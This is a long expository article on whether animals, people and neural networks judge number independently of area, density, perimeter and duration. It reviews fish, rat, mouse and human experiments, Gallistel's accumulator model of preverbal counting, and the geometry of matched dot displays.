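# Numerosity Independent of Other Attributes as a Criterion for Number Sense in Animals and Artificial Systems

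## Number, numerosity and the attributes that vary with them

In many experiments on number, an animal chooses between two displays, such as a panel with 8 dots and one with 16. If it keeps picking the 16 over many trials, while the panels swap sides and the dots change position, it has learned to choose the display with more of something, but that may not be number. Sixteen dots usually cover more surface than eight, have more edge and take up more room on the panel, so an animal with no grasp of number could still be right nearly every time.

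Psychologists and biologists have argued over such choices for decades, because they bear on whether a mind without language can perceive number. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel holds that animals represent the number of items in a set as a property separable from the properties of the items, and that they arrive at it by a kind of counting without words. Others think that animals, and people who are not counting, rely on attributes such as area and density. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial neural networks.

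### What changes when the dots double

In the simplest pair of displays, black dots of identical size are scattered over two white panels of equal size, with 8 dots on one panel and 16 on the other. The table lists what else differs between the two displays. Its last row covers items presented one after another, such as flashes or tones.

| Attribute | What it is | From 8 items to 16 |
|---|---|---|
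| Total area | Summed surface of all the items | Doubles |
| Total perimeter | Summed length of the items' edges | Doubles |
| Convex hull | Smallest convex outline around all the items, like a rubber band stretched round them | Usually grows, by an amount that depends on where the dots fall |
| Density | Number of items divided by the area of the field in which they lie | Doubles |
| Brightness | Overall light from the display | Falls (it would rise with white dots on black) |
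| Duration | Time from the first item of a sequence to the last | Roughly doubles, at a steady rate |

Each of these is a non-numerical attribute, meaning a measurable property of a display or sequence other than the number of items in it. Some follow number more closely than others. Harvey and Dumoulin (2017), in *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses*, measured them in five commonly used kinds of display. When all the items had one fixed size, the correlation with number on logarithmic scales was 1 for total perimeter and 0.76 for the area inside the convex hull.

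An experimenter can break any one of these links. Shrinking the dots in the more numerous set until both sets cover the same surface removes total area as a clue, but dot size then indicates which set has more dots. Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, points out that no single display can control every attribute.

In *Large Number Discrimination by Mosquitofish*, Agrillo, Piffer and Bisazza (2010) placed one fish at a time in a small chamber with two doors, one marked with a card showing 4 small figures and the other with a card showing 8. Only the door with the correct number (4 for half the fish, 8 for the rest) opened to let the fish rejoin its companions. During training the experimenters drew the figures at random from a pool of about a hundred, so the larger set usually covered more surface too. All ten fish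 learned the task. The experimenters then blocked both doors, matched the two cards on one attribute at a time, and recorded which door each fish tried first. The fish still favoured the number they had learned when brightness, density or overall space was matched, but they performed at chance when total area was matched.

So fish that seemed to tell 4 from 8 had been relying on surface area, and this could not be seen from their training scores. Solé Pi, Espino and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous or discrete magnitudes?*, describe the same drop in performance in an earlier experiment on cats that had learned to tell 2 dots from 3. They caution that the cats may have used area and number together, and that changing just one may have been enough to confuse them.

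Mosquitofish may be able to use number. Agrillo and colleagues trained another 11 fish on cards matched from the start for total area, brightness and either density or overall space. They could not match both density and overall space on the same card, because one increases as the other decreases. Ten of the fish learned, and the group chose correctly on about 68% of trials. However, the matching made small figures more common in the larger set, which gave the fish another possible cue. Nine fish therefore took a further test in which all the figures were identical, and they scored about 62%, still above chance. Total area was again a possible cue in this test, since 8 identical figures cover twice the area of 4. Neither stage rules out every cue other than number, so the case for number depends on the reasonable assumption that the fish used the same cue in both.

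An animal may rely on one cue when all are available but be able to use another when an experimenter removes the easier ones. Its choice of 16 items over 8 does not by itself establish which cue it used, or which it could use if the easier ones were removed.

### Number, numerosity and number sense

Numerosity, or set size, is how many items a set contains, considered as something a subject may perceive or estimate without number words. Number is more abstract. Seven is what seven apples and seven knocks have in common, and a person can reason about it when neither is present. In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, the philosophers Clarke and Beck say that someone can see a collection of apples as seven in number without seeing the number seven itself, much as someone can see a door as red without seeing redness on its own. They also warn that some critics use "numerosities"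 for a substitute that falls short of real number. In most experimental work, including Nieder's, the word just means the number of items.

Number sense is the hypothesised capacity, shared by humans and other animals, to represent numerosity approximately and without language. Many researchers call it the approximate number system, but *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* (Zanon, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) also counts the precise tracking of very small sets as part of number sense and keeps "approximate number system" for larger quantities. The word "sense" is used loosely, because no organ is dedicated to number as the eyes are to vision. *Is 'number sense' a sense?* (Matsushima, 2025) suggests that number might enter where the brain selects among possible actions rather than in perception. The capacity remains a hypothesis, and an animal's success at distinguishing 8 dots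 from 16 is evidence for it only if the animal did not distinguish them by area.

### Counting, estimating and keeping track of a few

Humans have at least two, and perhaps three, ways of judging how many things there are. One is exact verbal counting, in which a person pairs each item with one word from a memorised list, and the last word gives the number. It works for sets of any size but takes years to learn. Adults count so readily that experimenters have to prevent it, by flashing dots too briefly to count or by making people repeat a word such as "the" during the task.

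Approximate estimation does not require words. A person can tell at a glance which of two crowds is larger if they differ by enough, and there seems to be no upper limit on the size of the crowds. The error in the estimates grows with the number.

People and some animals are fast and nearly perfect at judging sets of up to about four objects. A common explanation is that they use attention to store each object as a separate entry in memory. A system can do this without storing their total number. The usual evidence for such a system is that accuracy with these small sets does not depend on the ratio between the numbers compared. Agrillo (2013) explains in *One vs. two non-symbolic numerical systems?* that people are about as accurate when comparing 3 with 4 as when comparing 1 with 4, but much more accurate when comparing 6 with 24 than when comparing 18 with 24.

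Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate system. Zanon and colleagues cite several experiments in which ratio affected judgements of small sets, which suggests that estimation also operates below four. The dispute matters less for 8 against 16, since both numbers are well above any proposed limit of the tracking system. Because of this dispute, however, findings about 2 against 3 may not apply to 8 against 16. Mosquitofish that the same laboratory had earlier trained on 2 against 3 figures relied on both the figures' total area and the overall space they occupied. With 4 against 8, overall space made no difference.

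### Weber's law, and why it does not settle the matter

Estimates of number follow a rule that the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber found for sensations such as weight. Weber's law states that what makes two quantities easy or hard to tell apart is their ratio, not their difference. If *I* is the starting quantity and Δ*I* the smallest change that a subject can reliably notice, then

Δ*I* / *I* = *c*

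where *c* is a constant for that subject and that kind of quantity. So 8 against 16 is as hard as 16 against 32, although the gap has grown from 8 to 16. And 16 against 24 is harder than 8 against 16, although the gap is 8 both times.

Six-month-old infants behave this way in an experiment by Xu and Spelke that Clarke and Beck describe. Infants who had seen arrays of 8 dots until they lost interest looked longer again at 16 or 4 dots, but not at 12. Those who had grown used to 16 dots looked longer again at 32 or 8, but not at 24. Agrillo and colleagues found a similar pattern in mosquitofish. Accuracy did not differ significantly between 4 against 8, 15 against 30 and 100 against 200, all in the ratio 1:2, though the researchers concede that with only six fish they could have missed a small difference. In another six fish, accuracy depended strongly on the ratio. These fish could tell 7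 from 14 and 8 from 12, but performed at chance with 9 against 12.

*Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?* revisits a much-cited experiment in which people estimated the number of dots in displays of 10 to 80, and points out that the results seem to depart from Weber's law from about 40 dots upward. Still, sensitivity to ratio is among the most consistent findings in the field, and Nieder calls it a clear sign of an approximate number system.

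Ratio dependence may be evidence of number sense in an experiment that has already dealt with the other attributes, but it cannot be by itself, because judgements of other quantities depend on ratio too. *Seeing Flames, Perceiving Quantity* notes ratio effects for spatial extent and duration as well as for number, in both children and adults. In *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus is altered*, twenty people compared the lengths of vibrations on the skin. The smallest difference they could notice was about 73 milliseconds for a 500-millisecond vibration, 124 for 1,000 and 194 for 1,500, or roughly 13% throughout. Solé Pi and colleagues found a similar pattern for area when they offered cats two portions of food in the same shape. The cats preferred the larger portion when the smaller had half its area, but not when it had two thirds.

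If every dot has area *a*, then *n* dots have total area *na*. The ratio between the total areas of two displays is therefore *n*₁*a* / *n*₂*a* = *n*₁ / *n*₂, the same as the ratio between their numbers. If an animal judged area and obeyed Weber's law, its accuracy would depend only on this ratio, so it would find 8 dots against 16 as hard to tell apart as 16 against 32. Its errors would look just like those of an animal that judged number.

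Errors that follow Weber's law count against the idea that a subject was judging texture. Clarke and Beck report that when dots are so crowded that people see a texture rather than separate things, discrimination follows a square-root rule instead. Weber-like errors don't help rule out total area, or duration when the items come in sequence, which are the alternatives experimenters most often have to worry about.

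### The independence criterion

Neither a correct choice nor the pattern of errors is enough to establish number sense, so researchers also apply the independence criterion, which requires that a subject's judgements or internal states follow numerosity when non-numerical attributes vary or stay constant. No single display can include all the controls, so experimenters spread them over many displays. Total area is equal in some displays and density is equal in others, and the subject cannot predict which kind comes next.

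Whether an animal, person or machine meets the criterion is a separate question from what meeting it proves. The first depends on which attributes the experiments controlled, how well they controlled them, and what it takes to judge number independently of area, density and circumference. The second would remain open even if every experiment were perfect. For example, a turnstile advances by one for each person who passes, regardless of height or speed. Its reading depends only on numerosity, yet few people would credit it with a sense of number.

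Artificial neural networks give machines a more serious place in the subject. An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activity. Training runs the network on many examples and gradually changes the weights so that its outputs come closer to some goal, such as naming the object in a picture or reproducing the picture. Nobody writes in a rule for the task, and researchers have to find out afterwards what the units have come to respond to.

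Even a small network of this kind can do well with quantities. Agrillo and colleagues cite a simulation in which fewer than 25 units were enough to match the performance of amphibians or fish. Networks can also take the same tests as living subjects. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* reports an experiment in which people and networks indicated which of two images contained more dots. The number of dots varied independently of their size and spacing. Researchers can also read the activity of every unit in a network for every image, which lets them apply the criterion to its internal states as well as its answers.

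## Gallistel's account of preverbal counting

*Animal Cognition* (1989), Gallistel's review of research on how animals represent space, time and number, sets two conditions for an animal to have a concept of number. The animal must represent numerosity as a property of the set, separable from the properties of the items in it, and its brain must perform operations on numerosities that mirror arithmetic, such as adding or ordering them. An animal could meet the first condition without the second. For example, it might recognise three items, whatever they were, but be unable to combine three with four. Gallistel's theory of preverbal counting is about how the brain comes to represent a numerosity, so it bears mostly on whether numerosity is separable.

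Gallistel's test of separability is immediate transfer. Suppose a rat has learned to press one lever after two tones and another after four. It may have learned something that only tones have, such as their total loudness. If the rat still presses the correct levers when the experimenter replaces the tones with flashes of light, what it learned applies to flashes too. The transfer has to be immediate, because a rat that needed a few hundred rewarded trials with flashes might have learned a new task. Gallistel cited experiments in which rats and chimpanzees transferred at once to new kinds of item or to another sense.

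A rat that had learned about duration rather than number would also pass the transfer test, because four flashes usually take longer than two, just as four tones do.

Area and outline play little part in this evidence because a series of tones or lever presses has neither. Gallistel, Gelman and Cordes (2005), in *The Cultural and Evolutionary History of the Real Numbers*, mention area and density as further quantities that a brain might represent, alongside duration and length. The usual spatial controls come from researchers who work with things laid out in space. Thomas and Lorden recall a complaint from 1980 that nobody could tell from the published accounts of an earlier chimpanzee experiment whether the animals had used area instead of number. Kobylkov and colleagues (2023), in *Neural coding of numerousness*, give the usual controls as total area, perimeter, arrangement and density.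 Gelman and Cordes describe a "magic" task that Rochel Gelman, Gallistel's co-author, ran with young children. The experimenter secretly altered a set, for example by changing its length or density, to find out whether the children would treat its number as unchanged.

### Rats that counted and timed at once

Gallistel's theory builds on four experiments with rats. Meck and Church (1983), in *A Mode Control Model of Counting and Timing Processes*, began with signals whose number and duration varied together. Ten rats heard cycles of half a second of noise followed by half a second of silence. Pressing the left lever earned food after 2 cycles (2 seconds), and pressing the right lever earned food after 8 cycles (8 seconds). A rat could choose the correct lever by number, duration or both.

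After 15 days the experimenters mixed in unrewarded test signals. Some lasted 4 seconds and had 2 to 8 cycles, while others had 4 cycles and lasted 2 to 8 seconds. The rats pressed the "many" lever more often as the number of cycles rose with duration fixed, and also as duration rose with number fixed. A rat that had learned only about duration should have treated all the 4-second signals alike. The rats had learned both cues, although either one would have earned them the same food.

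The indifference point is the signal after which a rat presses each lever half the time. The Weber fraction measures how imprecise the rat's judgement is. It is half the difference between the signals after which the rat presses "many" on one quarter and on three quarters of trials, divided by the indifference point. The rats' indifference points were close to 4 for both number and duration, and their Weber fractions for the two were almost the same.

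With the total duration fixed at 4 seconds and noise filling half of every cycle, the rats heard exactly 2 seconds of noise however many bursts there were, so they can't have been adding up the time the sound was on. The rate of the bursts did change with their number, but both training signals had run at one cycle per second, so rate had never predicted which lever would bring food. The main weakness is that the figures come from a single day. By the next session, the rats' choices no longer depended strongly on either number or duration, probably because they had learned that signals of 4 cycles or 4 seconds never brought food.

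In the second experiment, the same ten rats learned to use each cue when the other was uninformative. They then took the test after injections of saline or methamphetamine, a stimulant already known to make rats respond as if more time had passed. As expected, the drug lowered the indifference point for duration. It lowered the indifference point for number by about as much, while the Weber fractions stayed between 0.25 and 0.26. So the rats were no less precise on the drug, but they needed fewer bursts to respond "many".

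The third experiment was a transfer test with four of these rats. Mild electric shocks filled the silences that had separated the bursts of noise in training. When the whole signal lasted 4 seconds, the rats pressed "many" on 8% of trials after one noise and one shock, and on 85% after four noises and four shocks. Four noises alone had been their indifference point, so if they had ignored the shocks, they should have pressed each lever about equally often after four noises and four shocks. They seem to have added the shocks to the noises. The shocks totaled 2 seconds in both cases, so the rats weren't responding to how much shock they got.

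| Meck and Church's measure | Number | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference point, first experiment | 4.02 cycles | 4.07 seconds |
| Weber fraction, first experiment | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Indifference point after salt water | 4.02 cycles | 4.05 seconds |
| Indifference point after methamphetamine | 3.73 cycles | 3.68 seconds |
| "Many" or "long" presses, smaller noise-and-shock signal | 8% | 6% |
| "Many" or "long" presses, larger noise-and-shock signal | 85% | 89% |

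Meck and Church concluded that rats count and time with the same internal mechanism. Two separate mechanisms could have been equally sensitive by coincidence, but Meck and Church thought a single mechanism was the simpler explanation. The drug result is better evidence than the matching sensitivities, though a stimulant with broad effects on the brain might speed up two mechanisms as easily as one. Meck and Church replied that such a drug doesn't shift every judgement, since pigeons trained to distinguish colours by wavelength had shown no such shift on amphetamine.

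### The pacemaker and the accumulator

Meck and Church adapted their mechanism from an existing model of how animals time intervals. It works in five steps.

1. A pacemaker somewhere in the brain emits pulses at a steady rate, λ.
2. A switch lets the pulses through. To time a signal, the switch stays closed from beginning to end, or only while the sound is on. To count, it closes for a short fixed period, δ, at the start of each event, no matter how long the event lasts.
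3. An accumulator adds up the pulses that get through. After *n* events its level is *A* = λδ*n*, so each event has added the same increment, λδ.
4. Memory holds the levels that led to food in the past, *F* for the "few" lever and *M* for the "many" lever.
5. The rat compares the current level with both remembered levels and presses the lever for the closer one.

The last step compares levels by ratio. The current level *A* is closer to *M* than to *F* when *M*/*A* is smaller than *A*/*F*, that is, when *A* is greater than √(*FM*). With training signals of 2 and 8, the changeover should therefore come at √(2 × 8) = 4. If rats compared levels by subtraction, it would come at the midpoint, 5. The observed indifference points of 4.02 and 4.07 fit the ratio rule well.

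The drug effect follows from the same equation. A faster pacemaker puts more pulses into each increment, so the accumulator reaches the old changeover level after fewer events. If λ rises by 10%, the changeover falls from 4 events to 4/1.1, or about 3.6, which is near the 3.73 that Meck and Church measured. A rat that counts and times the same signal would need two switches and two accumulators, but one pacemaker could feed both.

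If the accumulator holds the same kind of quantity after counting as after timing, a rat might apply a rule learned for one to the other. In the fourth experiment, six new rats learned to press one lever after 2 seconds of continuous noise and another after 4 seconds. They then heard sequences of 10 to 20 bursts, each a second long and followed by a second of silence. The rats tended to press the "short" lever after 10 bursts and the "long" lever after 20. Had they been timing the sequences, they should have pressed "long" every time, because every sequence lasted at least 20 seconds. Their indifference points were 2.84 seconds of continuous noise and 14.1 bursts, so each burst seemed to add as much to the accumulator as about 0.2 seconds of timing.

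The significance of this figure is open to question. Meck and Church conceded that the rats might have counted the silences too, at 100 milliseconds each, or might have waited about 800 milliseconds in each cycle and then timed the remaining 200. They chose the range of 10 to 20 bursts after a pilot study and calculated the 200 milliseconds from the results, but Gallistel and colleagues retell the experiment as if the rate of exchange had been known first and had made the test possible. Correctly predicting the 200 milliseconds in advance would have been much stronger evidence.

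The 200-millisecond figure also has a simpler explanation. The rats may have learned where the middle of a range lies. The geometric middle of 2 and 4 seconds is √8, or 2.83, and that of 10 and 20 bursts is √200, or 14.14. Dividing the first by the second gives exactly 0.2 seconds per burst. Balci and Gallistel (2006), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Quantitative Discriminations*, repeated the experiment with people, who transferred the rule from durations to numbers regardless of the scaling between the two ranges. They concluded that people match proportions within each range. Rats may be different, because Meck and Church chose 10 to 20 after their pilot study indicated that the rats would shift from "short" to "long" over those numbers, which would be odd if any range would work. Still, the 200-millisecond figure looks like the least secure of their findings.

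Gallistel and Gelman adopted Meck and Church's mechanism as a general account of number without language. *Preverbal and Verbal Counting and Computation* (1992) describes a preverbal system in which this mechanism rapidly but inaccurately generates magnitudes that represent numerosities. They illustrate it without pulses, as do Gallistel and colleagues. For each item, the brain does the equivalent of pouring one cup of liquid into a graduate, a tall measuring vessel. After the last item, the level in the graduate is the mental magnitude that represents the number of items, and the brain stores it in memory. The theory accounts for separability because the cup is the same size whatever the item, so a large dot, a short tone and a shock would each add the same amount.

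### Why the noise grows in proportion to the number

If animals count with an accumulator, the pattern of their errors suggests that the mistakes don't come from occasionally skipping an item or counting one twice.

Suppose a counter skips each item independently with probability *p*. Over *n* items, the standard deviation of the count is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which grows with the square root of *n*. If the counter misses one item in ten on average, the standard deviation is 1.2 for 16 items and 2.4 for 64. It halves relative to the number of items, because mistakes in a long count partly cancel out. Judgements should therefore become relatively more accurate as numbers grow. Cordes, Gelman and colleagues (2001), in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, point out that 30 and 20 should then be easier to tell apart than 3 and 2, contrary to Weber's law.

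Animals show a different pattern in the classic lever-pressing experiments. In a procedure that Francis Mechner devised in 1958, a rat had to press one lever at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 times before a press on another lever would bring food. Platt and Johnson (1971) had the rat put its head into a feeding alcove instead of pressing the second lever. Extra presses took only effort, but going to the alcove too early brought a 10-second time-out. Gallistel and colleagues report that for requirements from 4 to 24, the rats were most likely to stop pressing at the required number or slightly beyond it. The spread in the number of presses grew in proportion to the required number.

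This is scalar variability, meaning noise whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the quantity. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, called the coefficient of variation, stays constant. Scalar variability leads directly to Weber's law. Let two numerosities *n*₁ and *n*₂ produce magnitudes with those means and with standard deviations *wn*₁ and *wn*₂, where *w* is the constant coefficient of variation. How well an animal can tell them apart depends on the gap between the means relative to the combined noise:

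(*n*₂ − *n*₁) / (*w*√(*n*₁² + *n*₂²)) = (*r* − 1) / (*w*√(1 + *r*²)), where *r* = *n*₂/*n*₁

Only the ratio is left on the right-hand side, as Weber's law requires.

Noise of this kind requires something that disturbs the whole count at once. Meck and Church assumed that the pacemaker runs a little faster on some trials than on others. On a fast trial, every increment is too large by the same proportion, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Gallistel and colleagues attribute the noise to memory. They suppose that reading the same stored level on different occasions gives slightly different values, with more variation for larger levels. Both accounts predict a constant coefficient of variation, so lever-press data alone can't distinguish them.

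People behave like the rats when they can't count in words. Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999) showed adults a numeral between 7 and 25 and asked them to press a key that many times, quickly and without counting. The average number of presses and the variability in that number both rose in proportion to the target, as Cordes and colleagues recount. The participants were probably not timing themselves, because they were much more variable when asked to reproduce time intervals, and their estimates of how long a run of presses had taken were very inaccurate.

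The participants might still have counted under their breath, so Cordes and colleagues had eight adults say "the" aloud with every press, and had most of the same people count aloud in other sessions. They plotted the coefficient of variation against the number of presses, both on logarithmic scales. Scalar variability predicts a slope of 0, and miscounting predicts a slope of −0.5. The average slope was −0.06 when people said "the", −0.51 when they counted in full, and −0.69 when they counted aloud but started again at one after every ten. With so few participants the slopes are uncertain, and for full counting the difference from 0 just missed statistical significance. But the same people's variability followed a different pattern when they could count in words, which is hard to explain if they were also counting silently while saying "the".

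The data from the "the" condition also bear on whether small sets have a separate system. The coefficient of variation was about the same for targets of 2 to 5 as for larger ones, as expected if one accumulator handles both. But producing presses is a different task from seeing a few objects at a glance, and Cordes and colleagues allow that small sets might behave differently when seen at a glance.

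Stronger evidence on noise comes from a study of decision-making rather than number. In *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2015) trained seven rats to watch lights flash on their left and right, then go to the side with more flashes. Over more than half a million trials, the noise in the rats' estimates grew in proportion to the number of flashes. This surprised the researchers, because in standard models of such decisions each flash adds its own independent error, which would make noise grow with the square root of the number of flashes. When the difference in flashes between the two sides was held constant, each extra flash lowered accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while an extra second with the same number of flashes lowered it by 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

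Scalar variability doesn't always hold. *The Discrimination and Representation of Relative and Absolute Number*, a thesis on pigeons and humans, describes experiments in which the coefficient of variation fell as numbers rose towards 8 and levelled off only above that. Below 8, the pattern looks more like verbal counting, even in subjects without language.

### In what sense it is counting

Some researchers keep the word "counting" for the use of labels, and call what Meck and Church's rats did number discrimination. Gallistel calls it counting because of the principles he and Gelman proposed in *The Child's Understanding of Number* (1978), which any procedure must follow to be counting. Le Corre and colleagues list the three central ones in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*. Each item gets exactly one tag (one-to-one correspondence).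 The tags always come in the same order (stable order). The last tag used stands for the size of the whole set (the cardinal principle). None of these principles requires the tags to be words.

In the accumulator, the tags are the successive levels of the liquid. Adding one cup for each item gives one-to-one correspondence. The levels can only rise, so they always occur in the same order. The final level stands for the set, which satisfies the cardinal principle. The 1978 book also included an abstraction principle, on which any collection of things can be counted. The accumulator satisfies this principle because the cup is the same size for every item. Gallistel and Gelman suggested that the preverbal process gives children their implicit grasp of these principles when they learn to count in words.

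Much depends on how the accumulator selects items to count and avoids counting any of them twice, but the theory leaves this almost entirely unspecified. With a series of tones this is easy, because each onset can trigger one increment and then the tone is over. Sixteen dots on a panel are all present at once, so an accumulator that processes them one at a time needs some way to keep track of those it has already counted. Elizabeth Spelke disagrees with the approach at a more basic level. In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017), she rejects the thesis that counting is central to number at all, a thesis that Gallistel and Gelman share with Susan Carey, their main opponent on where children's number concepts come from.

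Gallistel also thinks the accumulator produces real numbers, even though the brain adds one cup at a time, which might suggest whole numbers. The real numbers include fractions and values such as √2, and they can express any point on a continuous line.

Part of Gallistel's argument rests on the errors animals make when they judge number. They confuse a number with its neighbours, and less and less often with numbers further away, which is the pattern noise produces in a continuous quantity such as a voltage. Errors would follow a different pattern if the brain stored numbers as separate symbols, the way a computer stores strings of ones and zeros. In five binary digits, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so a single misread digit could turn 15 into 7, but turning it into 16 would take five errors.

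Duration is continuous, so if durations and numerosities share one kind of magnitude, that magnitude must be able to take values between the whole numbers. Gallistel and colleagues think animals also combine durations and numerosities. To know how often food turns up in a place, an animal has to divide the number of finds by a length of time, and the answer will rarely be whole. In their view, language later picked the whole numbers out of this older system, and mathematicians who extended the whole numbers to the reals were rediscovering something brains already had. In *Numbers and brains*, Gallistel (2017) goes further and suggests that "in brains, it's numbers all the way down".

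The confusion of neighbouring numbers is good evidence against a code like a computer's. It is weaker evidence that the number sense represents real numbers, because an imprecise representation of seven could still represent a whole number, and Clarke and Beck argue that the number sense represents rational numbers but not irrational ones.

### Number or elapsed time

An animal in the lever-press studies could press until enough time has passed, without counting, because 16 presses take a fairly regular amount of time. Meck and Church's test signals avoided this problem. Scalar variability doesn't show that the animal is counting, because remembered durations have it too. Gallistel and colleagues remark on how similar the data on number and duration look.

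Meck and Church describe two attempts to separate number from time by changing how fast animals pressed levers. In 1962, Mechner and Guevrekian made rats thirstier, and the rats pressed faster but still switched levers after about the same number of presses. Laties got a similar result with drugs ten years later. Wilkie and colleagues instead imposed blackouts after pigeons' pecks. When the blackouts varied at random, only number was a reliable guide, yet the birds did as well as when the blackouts were fixed.

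These experiments indicate that animals can use number when time is unreliable. They don't establish what an animal does in Mechner's original task, where both cues are available. Light, Cotten and colleagues (2019), including Gallistel, took up that question in *Evidence for a Mixed Timing and Counting Strategy in Mice*. They trained eight mice to press a lever several times before switching to a second lever for a drop of milk. Four mice had to press at least 10 times, and the other four at least 20. By the end of training, the mice earned milk on about 64% of trials.

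Mice pause at irregular moments while pressing, and the researchers used this to test whether they were counting or timing. Suppose a mouse has to make 20 presses and usually takes 10 seconds. On one run it has made 12 presses by the five-second mark, and on another only 8. If it is counting, both runs will end at around 20 presses, and the fast one will end early. If it is timing, both runs will end at around 10 seconds, and the fast one will contain more presses. So the number of presses at the halfway time should predict how long the run lasts if the mouse is counting, and the final number of presses if it is timing. The researchers also looked at how long a mouse took to reach half its usual number of presses. A slow first half should mean a longer run if the mouse is counting, but should not affect the run's duration if it is timing.

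All eight mice strongly showed this last sign of counting, but only half showed the other, a shorter run when they were ahead at the halfway time. Six also showed the sign of timing, ending with more presses when they were ahead at the halfway time. Measuring time from the first press instead of the start of the trial strengthened the evidence for timing in most of the mice. Most seem to have used both the number of presses and the elapsed time.

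Light and colleagues regard this behaviour as sensible. The mouse's count and sense of time are both noisy, and each carries information about when to switch in this task, so the mouse does better to use both. But a mouse that combines them will not follow number strictly when an experimenter varies the time, even though number partly guides it.

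## What it means to judge number independently of area, density and circumference

A mouse that combines its count with the elapsed time may or may not be judging number independently, depending on how strict the standard for independence is. Researchers have used at least four standards.

The weakest criterion is above-chance performance when an attribute other than number gives no clue to the answer. A subject passes or fails separately for each attribute. The mosquitofish trained on ordinary cards, for example, passed for density but failed for total area.

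Dominance is stricter because it requires number to influence the subject's judgements more than any other attribute does. Suppose someone always picks the set with the greater total circumference. If an experimenter shrinks the dots in the more numerous set until the total areas match, that set still has the greater total circumference, so this person will score well above chance without using number.

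Invariance requires that other attributes have no measurable effect on number judgments. Most adults seem to meet the dominance standard but not this one. In *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense*, DeWind (2014) tested 20 adults. Seventeen relied on number more than on any of ten other attributes, but the size or spacing of the dots also influenced all 17.

Gallistel's standard is transfer to new kinds of item or to another sense. A program that counts dark blobs in photographs might give the right number of dots whatever their size and spacing, and so meet the invariance standard, but it could not count a series of knocks on a door.

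A subject can also pass the transfer test but fail on invariance. Meck and Church's rats applied their training with noises to a mixture of noises and shocks, although duration had influenced their earlier choices about as much as number had.

Failure to transfer can be hard to interpret. *Failure to transfer or train a numerical discrimination using sequential visual stimuli* (Davis and Albert, 1987) describes rats that neither transferred a number discrimination to visual sequences nor learned one from them. If rats can't learn the task with visual sequences at all, their failure to transfer is little evidence of what they had learned before. Transfer can also be partial, as in *Numerical Cognition in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, where some monkeys transferred number from one mode of presentation to another, but only under limited conditions.

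### Why 8 and 16 dots can't differ in number alone

The "circumference" of a set of dots can mean its total perimeter or its convex hull. The convex hull depends on where the dots fall, but total perimeter and total area depend only on the number and size of the dots, so their relation to number can be calculated exactly.

A circle of area *a* has a circumference of 2√(π*a*), so a round dot with an area of 100 has a circumference of about 35.4. An experimenter who wants to compare 8 of these dots with a set of 16 dots has to choose what to keep equal between the two sets.

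| Display | Area of each dot | Total area | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dots | 100 | 800 | 284 |
| 16 dots, equal item area | 100 | 1,600 (doubles) | 567 (doubles) |
| 16 dots, equal total area | 50 | 800 | 401 (rises by 41%) |
| 16 dots, equal total perimeter | 25 | 400 (halves) | 284 |

If the number of dots doubles while their total area stays the same, each dot has half the area and its circumference is divided by √2. Total perimeter therefore grows by a factor of 2/√2, or about 1.41, which is a 41% increase. To keep total perimeter the same instead, each dot must have half the circumference and therefore a quarter of the area, so total area halves.

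In real experiments, holding total area constant can make total perimeter increase greatly with number. In *Electrophysiological evidence for notation independence in numerical processing*, people judged whether displays of 8 to 30 dots contained more or fewer than 15. When the dots' total area was fixed at 15 square centimetres, their total perimeter rose from 39 centimetres for 8 dots to 75 for 30. The geometry is also easy to get wrong. *A Two-Minute Paper-and-Pencil Test of Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Numerical Magnitude Processing* describes pairs with equal total perimeter in which the set with more dots also had more total area, which is impossible if all the dots in each set are identical circles.

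Total perimeter and total area together fix the number of dots. For *n* identical circles of radius *r*, the total perimeter is *P* = 2π*rn* and the total area is *A* = π*r*²*n*. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives *P*²/*A* = 4π*n*, so

*n* = *P*² / (4π*A*)

For the 8 dots, 283.6² / (4π × 800) = 8. If the dots within each display are identical circles, two displays with the same total perimeter and total area must therefore have the same number of dots. No pair of displays can differ in number and nothing else, so a complete control in that sense is impossible. DeWind makes the same point about other attributes, noting that two arrays that differ in number must also differ in either item area or total area, and in either field size or field area per dot.

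A subject that combined total perimeter and total area according to this formula would choose correctly in every controlled display of identical circles. Its choices would be the same as those of a subject that perceived number directly, and some theorists think that people and animals do estimate number from such combinations. An experimenter can rule out this formula by mixing dot sizes, which makes it give the wrong number. If half of 8 dots have a radius of 1 and the other half a radius of 3, it gives 6.4. But dividing total area by average item area gives the right number whatever the mixture. Experiments can therefore rule out particular attributes and combinations of them, but not every quantity from which number could be calculated.

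Density and overall space also can't both be matched, as with the mosquitofish cards, because 16 dots at the same density as 8 fill twice the space. *Ratio dependence in small number discrimination is affected by the experimental procedure* therefore matches overall space in half of the controlled trials and density in the other half.

Circumference can mean the total perimeter of the items or the length of the convex hull around the whole group, and controlling one does not control the other. When Harvey and Dumoulin kept total perimeter constant, the area inside the convex hull still had a correlation of 0.67 with number, on logarithmic scales. The correlation was 0.78 when they kept the items' total area constant.

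### Matching, randomising and opposing

The most common way to control for other attributes is to match one of them in each set of trials. The experiment with 8 to 30 dots kept dot size constant in a third of the trials, total area in another third and total perimeter in the rest. A subject that relied entirely on one of these attributes would have to guess in a third of the trials.

This works against a subject that always uses the same strategy, provided that the experimenter has matched the attribute it relies on. DeWind points out that few studies match total perimeter, so a subject that judged by it could pass most of them. Studies also often fail to match convex hull. *Using Hierarchical Linear Models to Examine Approximate Number System Acuity* (Braham, Elliott and Libertus, 2018) notes that Panamath, a free program used in many published studies, gives no control over convex hull,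 and that the more numerous set in its images usually has the larger hull.

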